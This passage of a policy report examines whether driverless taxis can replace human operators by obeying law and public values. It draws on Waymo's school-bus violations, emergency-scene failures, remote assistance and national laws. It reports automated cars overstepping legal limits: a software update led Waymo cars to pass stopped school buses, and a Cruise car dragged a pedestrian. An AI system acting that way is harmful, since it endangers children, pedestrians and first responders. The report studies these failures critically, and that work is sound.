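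Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and people from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. So even if every country wanted its cars to follow public values, a manufacturer would need different rankings for different places.

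One reason not to copy the results into software is that the participants were volunteers, many of them young, male and educated, so they did not represent their countries. Another is that the law should perhaps reject some popular preferences. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between potential victims by age, which conflicts with the participants' preference for sparing the young.

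The most common criticism is that automated cars will hardly ever face such stark choices between lives, but will constantly face smaller ones, such as how to treat a slow cyclist or how long to wait behind a van. Suryana (2026) reviews this objection in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft. The survey did not cover these smaller choices, and it is hard to infer people's views on them from their views on whom a car should kill.

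Surveys can also reveal what people want for themselves. Suryana cites a 2021 study whose participants favoured cars that protect their occupants above all else. A company could truthfully call this a public preference, yet the pedestrians who would bear the risk are members of the public too. People also disagree about the best way to perform ordinary manoeuvres, according to research Wongpiromsarn refers to.

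### What experts said about the double line

Suryana's dissertation gives the fullest account of the interviews with 18 specialists about the car stuck behind a cyclist at a double line. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. They watched a video of the scene, in which the opposite lane was empty. Suryana asked what would happen next and why, and many also volunteered what the car ought to do.

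Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Others expected it to end up overtaking, and five of them described the person inside taking control to do it. One said that staying behind with the other lane empty would look "stupid". An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to take over, so it lacks the fallback these specialists relied on.

Several participants said that the car *should* overtake, even if that meant crossing the line. They argued that a car crawling behind a cyclist would hold up everyone else, and that the resulting frustration could be dangerous. Only one explicitly said that the car should stay behind, and that was the only participant who specialized in the legal side of automated driving.

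The answers show that laws and public values can conflict. Crossing the line would break the law and go against the regulator's reasons, but it would fit a widely shared idea of sensible driving, and most of the specialists who took a side thought that obeying the line was wrong. Under the substitution claim, the car must follow both the law and public values, so it needs a way to decide between them, and the people it would have to satisfy disagree about which should take priority.

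The eighteen specialists do not represent the general public. They came mainly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, and people who study or build automated cars may be keener than local residents to see them keep moving. Still, Suryana and colleagues found that the specialists consistently put safety first, treated compliance with traffic rules as flexible, and traded off efficiency, comfort and public acceptance according to context. Censi and colleagues had likewise fixed only human safety at the top of their ranking. Agreement about the top rule is valuable, but it does not help the robotaxi behind the van choose among its three paths, because all of them are free of collisions.

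### Shrinking the number of open cases

Supporters of the substitution claim can reply that a car doesn't have to cope with every situation. Engineers already define an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions that a driving system can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a moral version that also covers where the system *ought* to operate. They compare it to the use of a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used only on nails.

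A city and a company could draw up such a domain together. They might keep robotaxis out of narrow streets with solid lines during the hours when most deliveries arrive, so nobody would need to decide how a robotaxi should treat a van there. Software could enforce the boundary by never planning a route across it, much as a safeguard in aircraft stops pilots from giving commands that would take the plane outside its safe limits.

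Excluding certain streets and times from service is a good answer to part of the problem. It reduces the number of hard choices and gives a public body a decision it can make, since officials can judge a map and a timetable far more easily than a planner's weights. But a van can stop on any street, so a taxi service could not operate if it avoided every place where one might stop. People who live on excluded streets also lose the service.

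Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries "will remain blurred", because people disagree about values and much of what matters cannot be measured. They conclude that humans, not the AI, must decide when a system should leave its domain. Kozlovski's first suggestion for future research is similarly to have the system detect when reasons do not settle a choice and pass that choice to a person. Kozlovski also warns that a system might be of little use if it declined to choose in every such case, because these cases are so common.

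Remote assistants may be able to handle the slow decisions. If each of 1,000 robotaxis met five blocked lanes a day and an assistant spent a minute on each, the company would need about ten people working eight-hour shifts. They would be making choices that a driver used to make, so the cars' good behaviour would still depend partly on people. Fast decisions, such as how much room to give a wobbling cyclist, cannot wait for a remote assistant. If no public body has made these decisions, the developer has to make them before the car sets off.

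## How well driverless taxis follow the law, and how much remote staff still do

Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. This rule leaves little to interpret, so a school bus is a better test than a stopped van of the substitution claim's fourth premise, that a system with no operator can reliably track society's reasons. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest driverless taxi fleet in the United States.

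### Passing stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had its stop arm out, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

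School districts counted more violations. Education Week (2026) reported 23 in Austin, which bus cameras recorded, and nine in Atlanta. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives 19 and six. Austin's figure of 19 dates from November 2025, so the count of 23 probably just covers more weeks. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

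Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed the cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. Waymo wrote that the car then "reasoned that it should proceed" to get out of the way.

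These cars had detected the bus and begun to obey the law. They then prioritized another public value, not holding up buses, although the law allows no exception for it here. Waymo responded by ranking staying stopped for a school bus above making way for other vehicles. The solid line posed the same kind of ranking problem, but here legislators had already set the order.

The cause is also worrying because nobody had changed how the cars treated school buses. Engineers changed the predictions, and an existing software feature began to make the cars break the law. A good record around school buses in July would have been poor evidence of how the same cars would behave in October. If an update can stop the cars from tracking the law, someone has to test for tracking again after every update.

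### Whether the violations stopped

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a software fix to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, and in December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and said no collisions had resulted. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses.

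Austin's school district disagreed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes its complaint that five violations came after Waymo wrote to reassure it on 5 November. Some of the cars may not have had the new software yet, so those five cases prove little. Later cases are stronger evidence. The district recorded violations on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported one on 25 March.

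In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents the agency identified came after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo answered that its cars had received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

Both statements are weaker than they sound. The rate of violations could have fallen sharply after the fix even though most of them came later. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, the period afterwards was much longer, and by February 2026 the fleet was driving twice as many miles a week. On the other hand, a period with few or no citations doesn't necessarily mean the cars were driving better, since a police officer has to issue each citation and schools close for the summer.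 The website Bot Mutiny (2026) points out that the public doesn't have the total count of violations, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate. The record does show that violations continued after the fix.

The 12 January incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, says that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin just before eight in the morning. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

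Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the robotaxi was no worse than the traffic around it. That matters if the standard is acceptable risk, but it is no evidence that the robotaxi was tracking the law.

The district had meanwhile asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in an email whether it had done so or planned to. In January 2026 the district, which could not require the change, was still making the same request.

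### Police officers, emergency scenes and dead traffic lights

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of automated vehicles about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter did not identify any incidents or companies (Carrier Management, 2026), so it can't be used to compare fleets with each other or with human drivers.

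Some individual cases are public. Good Morning America reported in December 2025 that a Waymo had taken a passenger into an apparent police standoff. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes how Waymos in San Francisco stalled, ran out of battery and had to be towed, most notoriously on the Fourth of July. Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026). The Washington Post found that Waymo's cars in San Francisco also received 589 parking tickets in 2024.

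Waymo says its cars strictly keep to posted speed limits. A speed limit is a fixed rule that a company can store in a map, while a stop arm, a flare or an officer's raised hand is an instruction someone gives on the spot. Many of the documented failures involve these on-the-spot instructions. This may partly reflect what gets reported, since police officers notice a car that ignores them and few people notice one that is slightly over the limit. But if the pattern is real, it is a serious problem for the claim that obeying laws and public values can replace operator control, because bus drivers, police officers and firefighters are among the people through whom society tells drivers what to do.

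On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco left traffic lights dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo (2025) reported that they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) said the cars wait for the answer, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

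At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual level, and some cars stood at dark intersections because nobody had answered their requests. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo pointed out that not all the stops were at dark signals, since some cars were held up by congestion or other drivers.

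Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing three weeks earlier, the company's representative had acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve when staff help each car separately.

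Koopman's distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the cars can do without people. They had the right rule and usually applied it without help. In the remaining cases, how quickly they followed it depended on how many people were available to answer their requests. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often.

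### A car that pulled over with a woman beneath it

An earlier crash shows how a normally sensible safety routine can cause harm. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

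Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to leave the traffic lane. This is normally good practice, because a car stopped in a lane may cause a second crash. The routine is meant to protect people from further harm, but that night, protecting them required the car to stay where it was.

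The Cruise car would have pulled over whether the woman was beneath it or safely on the pavement. Like the image classifier that responded to snow instead of wolves, it responded to something that usually accompanies the reason rather than the reason itself. Tracking includes detecting the relevant facts, so the car failed to track the reason even if only its perception was at fault and it would have stayed still had it known where she was. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would have had good reason to get out and look.

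After a collision in which a Cruise car dragged a woman, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The disagreement illustrates how much a regulator depends on the company to find out what a car did, even after a crash in the middle of a city. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

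### What crash rates show

Crash statistics are the best evidence in favour of driverless taxis. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, Waymo said that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo didn't explain its method in the letter, but two earlier studies give more detail.

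Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities, adjusting the human figures to match the places where Waymo drove. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) used liability insurance claims instead of police reports, which miss many minor crashes.

| Comparison | Miles | Result for Waymo | Who carried it out |
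|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury | Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re |
| Police-reported crashes, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, 92% fewer with injured pedestrians | Waymo |
| Letter to Markey, 2026 | 127 million | 90% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse | Waymo |

Waymo employees took part in all three comparisons, so the results should be treated with some caution. However, companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data, and the differences are too large to be explained by minor choices of method. The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, because road deaths in America occur at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, and the expected number over 127 million miles of average driving is only one or two.

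This strongly supports the view that acceptable risk is the right standard, but only weakly supports the claim that the cars follow the law, because most violations don't cause a crash. According to Waymo, its cars hit nobody in any of the incidents that led to the recall, so those incidents didn't change the crash rate. A patient may die because a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance, but the robotaxi's crash data won't include that death.

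Waymo's recall report adds that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people was fully working as they drove past the buses. That's reassuring about the children's safety, but the law requires a car to wait even if no child is in sight, partly because one might run out from behind the bus. A tester could check whether a car obeys the stop arm or only avoids collisions by parking a bus on an empty road with its stop arm out and nobody near it. A car that only avoids collisions might drive past and still have a perfect crash record.

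### What remote assistants do

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had written to seven companies to ask how much their vehicles depend on people. Six answered that their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, says its staff offer information or advice, and the lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe similar arrangements.

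Tesla is the exception in letting remote staff drive the car. They may take direct control as a last resort if the car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and may then drive it at up to 10. While they drive, they are operators. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

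Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. An assistant usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for another request. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and towing. In Santa Monica in January 2026, for example, a Waymo braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

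Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 or so. The number of cars on the road per assistant is probably lower, but Waymo treats it as confidential. With 70 on duty around the clock, assistants work 11,760 hours a week, and by the letter's figures the fleet provides about 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the assistants were never idle, each trip would get less than two minutes of their attention on average, so they can't be secretly driving the cars or supervising them continuously.

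Remote staff could still be helping very often. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo told Markey that the total number of requests is "not material" to how well its system performs, that the rate per mile has fallen, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Motional revealed only that unusual stationary obstacles once accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions and now account for about 6%.

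Cruise was more open, but only after its crash. In November 2023 it told CNBC that its cars requested help every four to five miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would send 800,000 to a million requests over the four million miles they now drive each week. Seventy assistants could spend 40 to 50 seconds on each. Nothing suggests that Waymo's rate is that high, but its staffing figures don't rule it out.

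Markey's office also questions who gives the advice. Half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences, although Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where the cars operate. Messages take about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between these assistants and the cars, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter a lot to somebody steering, but it matters much less when an answer takes several seconds anyway. Markey's office accepts that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Distance doesn't explain the mistake on East Oltorf Street, since that assistant was in Michigan.

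The same incident casts more doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles will reject bad advice. The car had asked whether the bus's signals were active because it couldn't determine this itself, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but that check won't catch illegal advice that the car can follow without hitting anyone, as it could when passing this bus.

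### When nobody answers

The companies all have a plan for a lost connection. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's lorries would do something similar, such as leaving the motorway. Motional's vehicles come to a controlled stop, and the company may send somebody to fetch them. Zoox also monitors how busy its staff are and says that if it runs short, it will call in more people or reduce the number of available taxis.

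During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars could still reach remote staff, but the answers came slowly. Because the connection worked, the cars waited in the road for a reply instead of pulling over. This is compatible with Waymo's statement to Markey that the cars usually resolve their own requests. But an average over all requests is not very informative, because the cars most needed staff in the minority of cases they couldn't resolve alone, and the blackout produced many of those at once.

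### Whether the staff replace the operator

Nobody at Waymo drives or continuously supervises the cars, so the remote assistants are not operators. To that extent, the company's taxis are a real example of what the substitution claim describes. But the assistants do part of an operator's work, including making some of the judgements on which obeying the law depends. When the car in Austin sent a query about whether the school bus had active signals, an assistant in another state in effect decided whether the law required the car to wait, and decided wrongly.

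Supporters of the claim can reply that the theory never required a car to track reasons by itself. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include people and institutions in the system that has to respond, so the remote assistants can be part of what tracks the law. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim as much about how companies are run as about how cars are designed, so the evidence has to cover both. If a company cut its remote staff or trained them badly, the system could stop tracking the law even if the software stayed the same.

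How much of the operator's job remote staff still do depends on how often the cars request help, how often the staff's response changes what a car does, and how the cars behave without help. Markey asked for the first two figures and received neither. A regulator could test the third by having a company run its cars past stopped school buses, police officers and dark traffic lights on a closed course, with remote assistance switched off.

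## Whom the law puts in the place of the missing driver

Traffic law places most of its duties on drivers, who must stop for school buses, hold a licence, talk to police officers and pay fines. Legislators who allow driverless cars can give those duties to someone else or drop them. They can also treat the car as if it had a driver, as the main international treaty on road traffic does.

### A driver on paper

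The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, an exception for automated driving, came into force in July 2022. Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed it in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). Under the article, the driver requirement "is deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system" that complies with domestic and international technical rules for vehicles and with "domestic legislation governing operation".

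No other law comes closer to the substitution claim, because here compliance with public rules takes the place of a person. The drafters described the system's task in terms that recall Michon's model of driving. The system carries out the "operational and tactical functions", which leaves strategic choices such as the destination to people.

The word "deemed" weakens the resemblance, though. Lawyers deem something true when they want the legal consequences to apply even if it isn't. The states agreed to treat a driverless car as having a driver so that it wouldn't breach the treaty, and they could do this without believing anyone controlled it. The article also doesn't specify who must be reachable or answer for a crash. Each state decides that for its own territory, and no state has to accept driverless cars merely because another does.

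Read literally, the article's exception applies only while the system complies, so a car that breaks the operating rules has no driver even in the legal sense, just when people most want to find one. But the drafters' explanation refers to type approval and self-certification, so they probably meant general compliance, not compliance in every manoeuvre. The United States, where Waymo runs its fleet, never joined the convention and is not bound by it.

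### A German supervisor who can allow an exception

Germany's law on driverless vehicles took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's newsletter, *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. In a Bundestag document, the government justified the law on the grounds that EU vehicle rules had always assumed a driver, and therefore a vehicle that somebody could fully control. Under the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a car may now drive itself within an approved operating area. It must also have a technical supervisor who is a "natürliche Person", meaning a human being and not a company.

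The supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres but need not watch the car continuously. In this report's terms, the supervisor is therefore a remote assistant with unusual authority, not an operator.

Section 1e of the Act covers a case very like the robotaxi behind the van. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must first stop in the safest place it can. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene to the supervisor, who decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

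German legislators trusted software to follow the law but not to decide when to break it. This gives some support to the view that exceptional cases need human judgment, though the human only has to be on call.

Since long before automation, German law has held a vehicle's keeper (roughly the person or company that runs it at their own expense) liable for the damage it does, even when the keeper is not at fault. A research paper from the Bundestag (2026) treats the technical supervisor as a new liable party and discusses a shift of liability towards manufacturers. Supervisors may be blamed for faults they could not have seen in a minute's look at camera images. The keeper's liability reduces this risk because an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the supervisor made a mistake.

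In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026), Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, asked legislators to let companies serve as supervisors. Employees would presumably still approve each manoeuvre, but the company could bear the legal duty. That would make a large fleet easier to staff, but the law would no longer guarantee the individual human that tracing requires.

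Federal authorities approve the vehicles and state authorities approve the areas where they run. Bitkom complains that adding a few adjoining streets can amount to applying again. This burdens companies, but it also means that a public body has looked at the streets before the cars arrive.

### Britain's two responsible companies

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car under the constant human supervision that some people demand would therefore not count as travelling autonomously.

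The government may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so it accepts some risk that the vehicle will break the law. Yet a single infraction allows the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. This gives the minister a great deal of discretion. For example, the minister could let a fleet keep running despite occasional stops in the wrong place, but take one off the road the same week it drove past a school bus.

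The minister must write a statement of principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The minister must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before the minister can authorise any vehicle, and either House can block a later revision within 40 days. This resembles Rahwan's society in the loop, because elected politicians vote on the standard the cars must meet. But the standard is too general to settle what a car should do about the van, since careful and competent drivers do both.

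The Act divides the missing driver's work between two parties:

- An **authorised self-driving entity** has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally.
- A **licensed operator** has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody in charge of the vehicle.

If the robotaxi passed too close to the van while pulling out around it, the government would hold the entity responsible. If it stood behind the van for an hour and nobody noticed, the operator would have to explain why. Under the part of the Act on criminal liability, a "user-in-charge", who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself, generally commits no offence through the way the car is driven, though the UK Parliament sets out exceptions. An earlier act, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a self-driving car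 and allows it to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Both responsible parties can be companies. Regulations may require them to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, but the individual would be responsible only for the information the company gives the government. Someone could do that job honestly without understanding how the car treats cyclists. The Act therefore does more to ensure that an organization is answerable than to ensure that a human is, in the sense of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory.

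The government had not brought this authorisation scheme into force by 12 June 2026. It said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### Californian notices and two-minute orders

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. The Miami Herald reported that Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), described the handling of such violations as a "gap". Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The state's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that installs the driving system in a car made by another company.

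The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must send it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car put people at risk. The notice carries no fine. The department investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026).

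The notices carry no fine, but losing the right to operate would trouble a company of Waymo's size far more than a fine of a few hundred dollars. Because every car runs the same software, a report about one U-turn may reveal a fault in thousands of cars. However, an officer has to see the violation, so the notices will give the department only a partial count.

The full rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also require a company to certify that its system is designed to comply with state traffic law and local ordinances, except when breaking them is necessary to make people safer. Unlike a German robotaxi, a Californian one may therefore break a rule without human approval, but only for safety.

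The company must also certify that it will update the software by the date any change in traffic law takes effect. Car B kept to the old speed limit for three weeks after the council lowered it, which would break this commitment. The commitment also covers local ordinances, so it does much to make the cars follow a council's decisions. But councils can't enforce it themselves. A company has to notify local authorities of the streets and hours in which its cars will run, while the state department grants and can revoke the permit.

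Remote staff must also be reachable at all times. They have to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car or have it moved. Those officials can also order a fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Nobody could clear human drivers from a neighbourhood that fast, so in an emergency Californian officials may have more control over robotaxis than over ordinary traffic, provided that the company's system works. However, the 30-second limit does not cover a car's requests for help from the company's own staff.

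The department approves a fleet if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. It can later reduce the number of cars, their operating area or their hours, or require a test driver or other support staff on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. California's basic test is therefore acceptable risk, but the state also holds a company responsible and can put a person back on board if the company falls short.

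### States that call the owner or the machine the operator

Other American legislatures wrote shorter rules. In 2017 Texas made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator for the purpose of judging whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. North Carolina made the vehicle's registered owner responsible for moving violations. Georgia's legal definition of a driver includes a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move with its automated driving system engaged.

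These rules have much the same effect when a robotaxi firm owns its cars and software, but their effects differ for privately owned cars. If a family's car drives itself to a repair shop and runs a red light on the way, North Carolina's rule makes the family responsible for software they can neither inspect nor change. They can pay the fine, but they cannot prevent the next violation. The rule makes someone answerable, but it does not ensure that anyone answerable understands the system, which tracing also requires.

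Texas has since added more public control. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially, and the state's motor vehicle department can suspend that authorisation.

Florida went furthest, with a 2019 law that deems the automated driving system itself to be the operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. This protects passengers from the risk of being treated as drivers of a car they only hailed. But software cannot pay a fine or be deterred by the loss of a licence. Other laws may still require owners, insurers and manufacturers to compensate an injured person, but the operator rule does not itself identify any of them.

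Florida's rule calls the software an operator, but that gives no public body any power over the software. The rule may still look like the purest form of the substitution claim because it puts a machine in the driver's place.

### The UN regulation and its unfinished twin

On 24 June 2026, twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted to establish a global technical regulation on automated driving. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). The vote did not change what any car may do on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start adopting some or all of the regulation into its own law, and to give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

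UN Regulation 185, a parallel text for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is still a draft as of December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported in June that the new rules would probably enter into force in about a month, which was too optimistic for Regulation 185.

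Both texts place their main duties on the manufacturer, who must build a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitor the cars after they go on sale. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the system must obey traffic law and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no single numerical threshold, so a lot depends on how demanding the reviewer is.

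This position is mostly that acceptable risk is the right standard and that a safe car must respect traffic law, among other things. National law still determines who pays a fine or compensates a victim.

People may still have to help a car comply. Draft guidance that Britain submitted in April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow a manufacturer either to use remote intervention to make a car follow a police officer's instructions or to let the officer drive it. The drafters evidently did not expect software to understand every hand signal.

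The rules are also still being debated. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to return to the question at a later meeting. Most people will never hear of that discussion, though it could affect how cars everywhere respond to a dog in the road.

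### Whether somebody always takes over the driver's duties

Legislators who remove the driver usually put another duty-holder in the driver's place, but the table shows two exceptions.

| Law | Who must be reachable | Who answers for violations | Who can withdraw permission | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 34 bis | Nobody specified | Each state decides | Each state, on its own territory | Laws can replace the operator |
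| Germany | A human supervisor | The keeper for damage, the supervisor for their own mistakes | Federal and state authorities | A human on call who must answer |
| Britain, once in force | The licensed operator | The authorised entity, through its authorisation | The Secretary of State | Someone must answer, and risk must be acceptable |
| California | Remote staff | The manufacturer, through its permit | The state DMV | Acceptable risk, plus someone who must answer |
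| Texas | Not settled by the operator rule | The owner of the driving system | The state motor vehicle department | Someone must answer |
| Florida | Not settled by the operator rule | On paper, the driving system | No special permit to withdraw, but legislators can change the law | None of the four |
| UN global regulation | No particular person | National law decides | National authorities | Acceptable risk |

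Article 34 bis is only a partial exception. It removes a treaty obstacle and leaves the operating rules to national legislators. Germany's legislators created the technical supervisor, but a state could also satisfy the article with rules that held nobody responsible. Florida is the clearer counterexample because its legislature could have put a person in the driver's place but chose the machine.

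Elsewhere, legislators sometimes relied more on people who had legal duties before anyone built a driverless car, such as German keepers and American vehicle owners. The driver's replacement also doesn't always take on all of the driver's responsibilities. Before July 2026, companies in California needed permits and insurance, so somebody was responsible for the cars in general, but the police had nobody to ticket for an illegal U-turn.

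Criminal responsibility is the part of the driver's role most likely to disappear. A human driver in Britain who kills someone through dangerous driving can go to prison. If an authorised car did the same thing, its user-in-charge would generally be immune, and the company could lose its authorisation and face other regulatory penalties. Companies commit a separate offence if they give false safety information or withhold it, but an honest company whose carefully tested car kills someone may not have committed any crime. The victim's family may not accept that outcome, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci probably would, since they think some gaps in culpability are unavoidable.

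The general pattern counts against the idea that obeying the law is enough by itself. Legislators in Germany, Britain and California all require cars to follow traffic law, and all of them also want a person or company to deal with when the cars don't. This shows what legislators were willing to permit, and they had practical reasons that have little to do with theories of control, such as needing someone to contact and someone who can pay compensation. But a government also needs that person or company to change how the cars drive, because a new speed limit has no effect on a sealed fleet until somebody has a duty to update the software.
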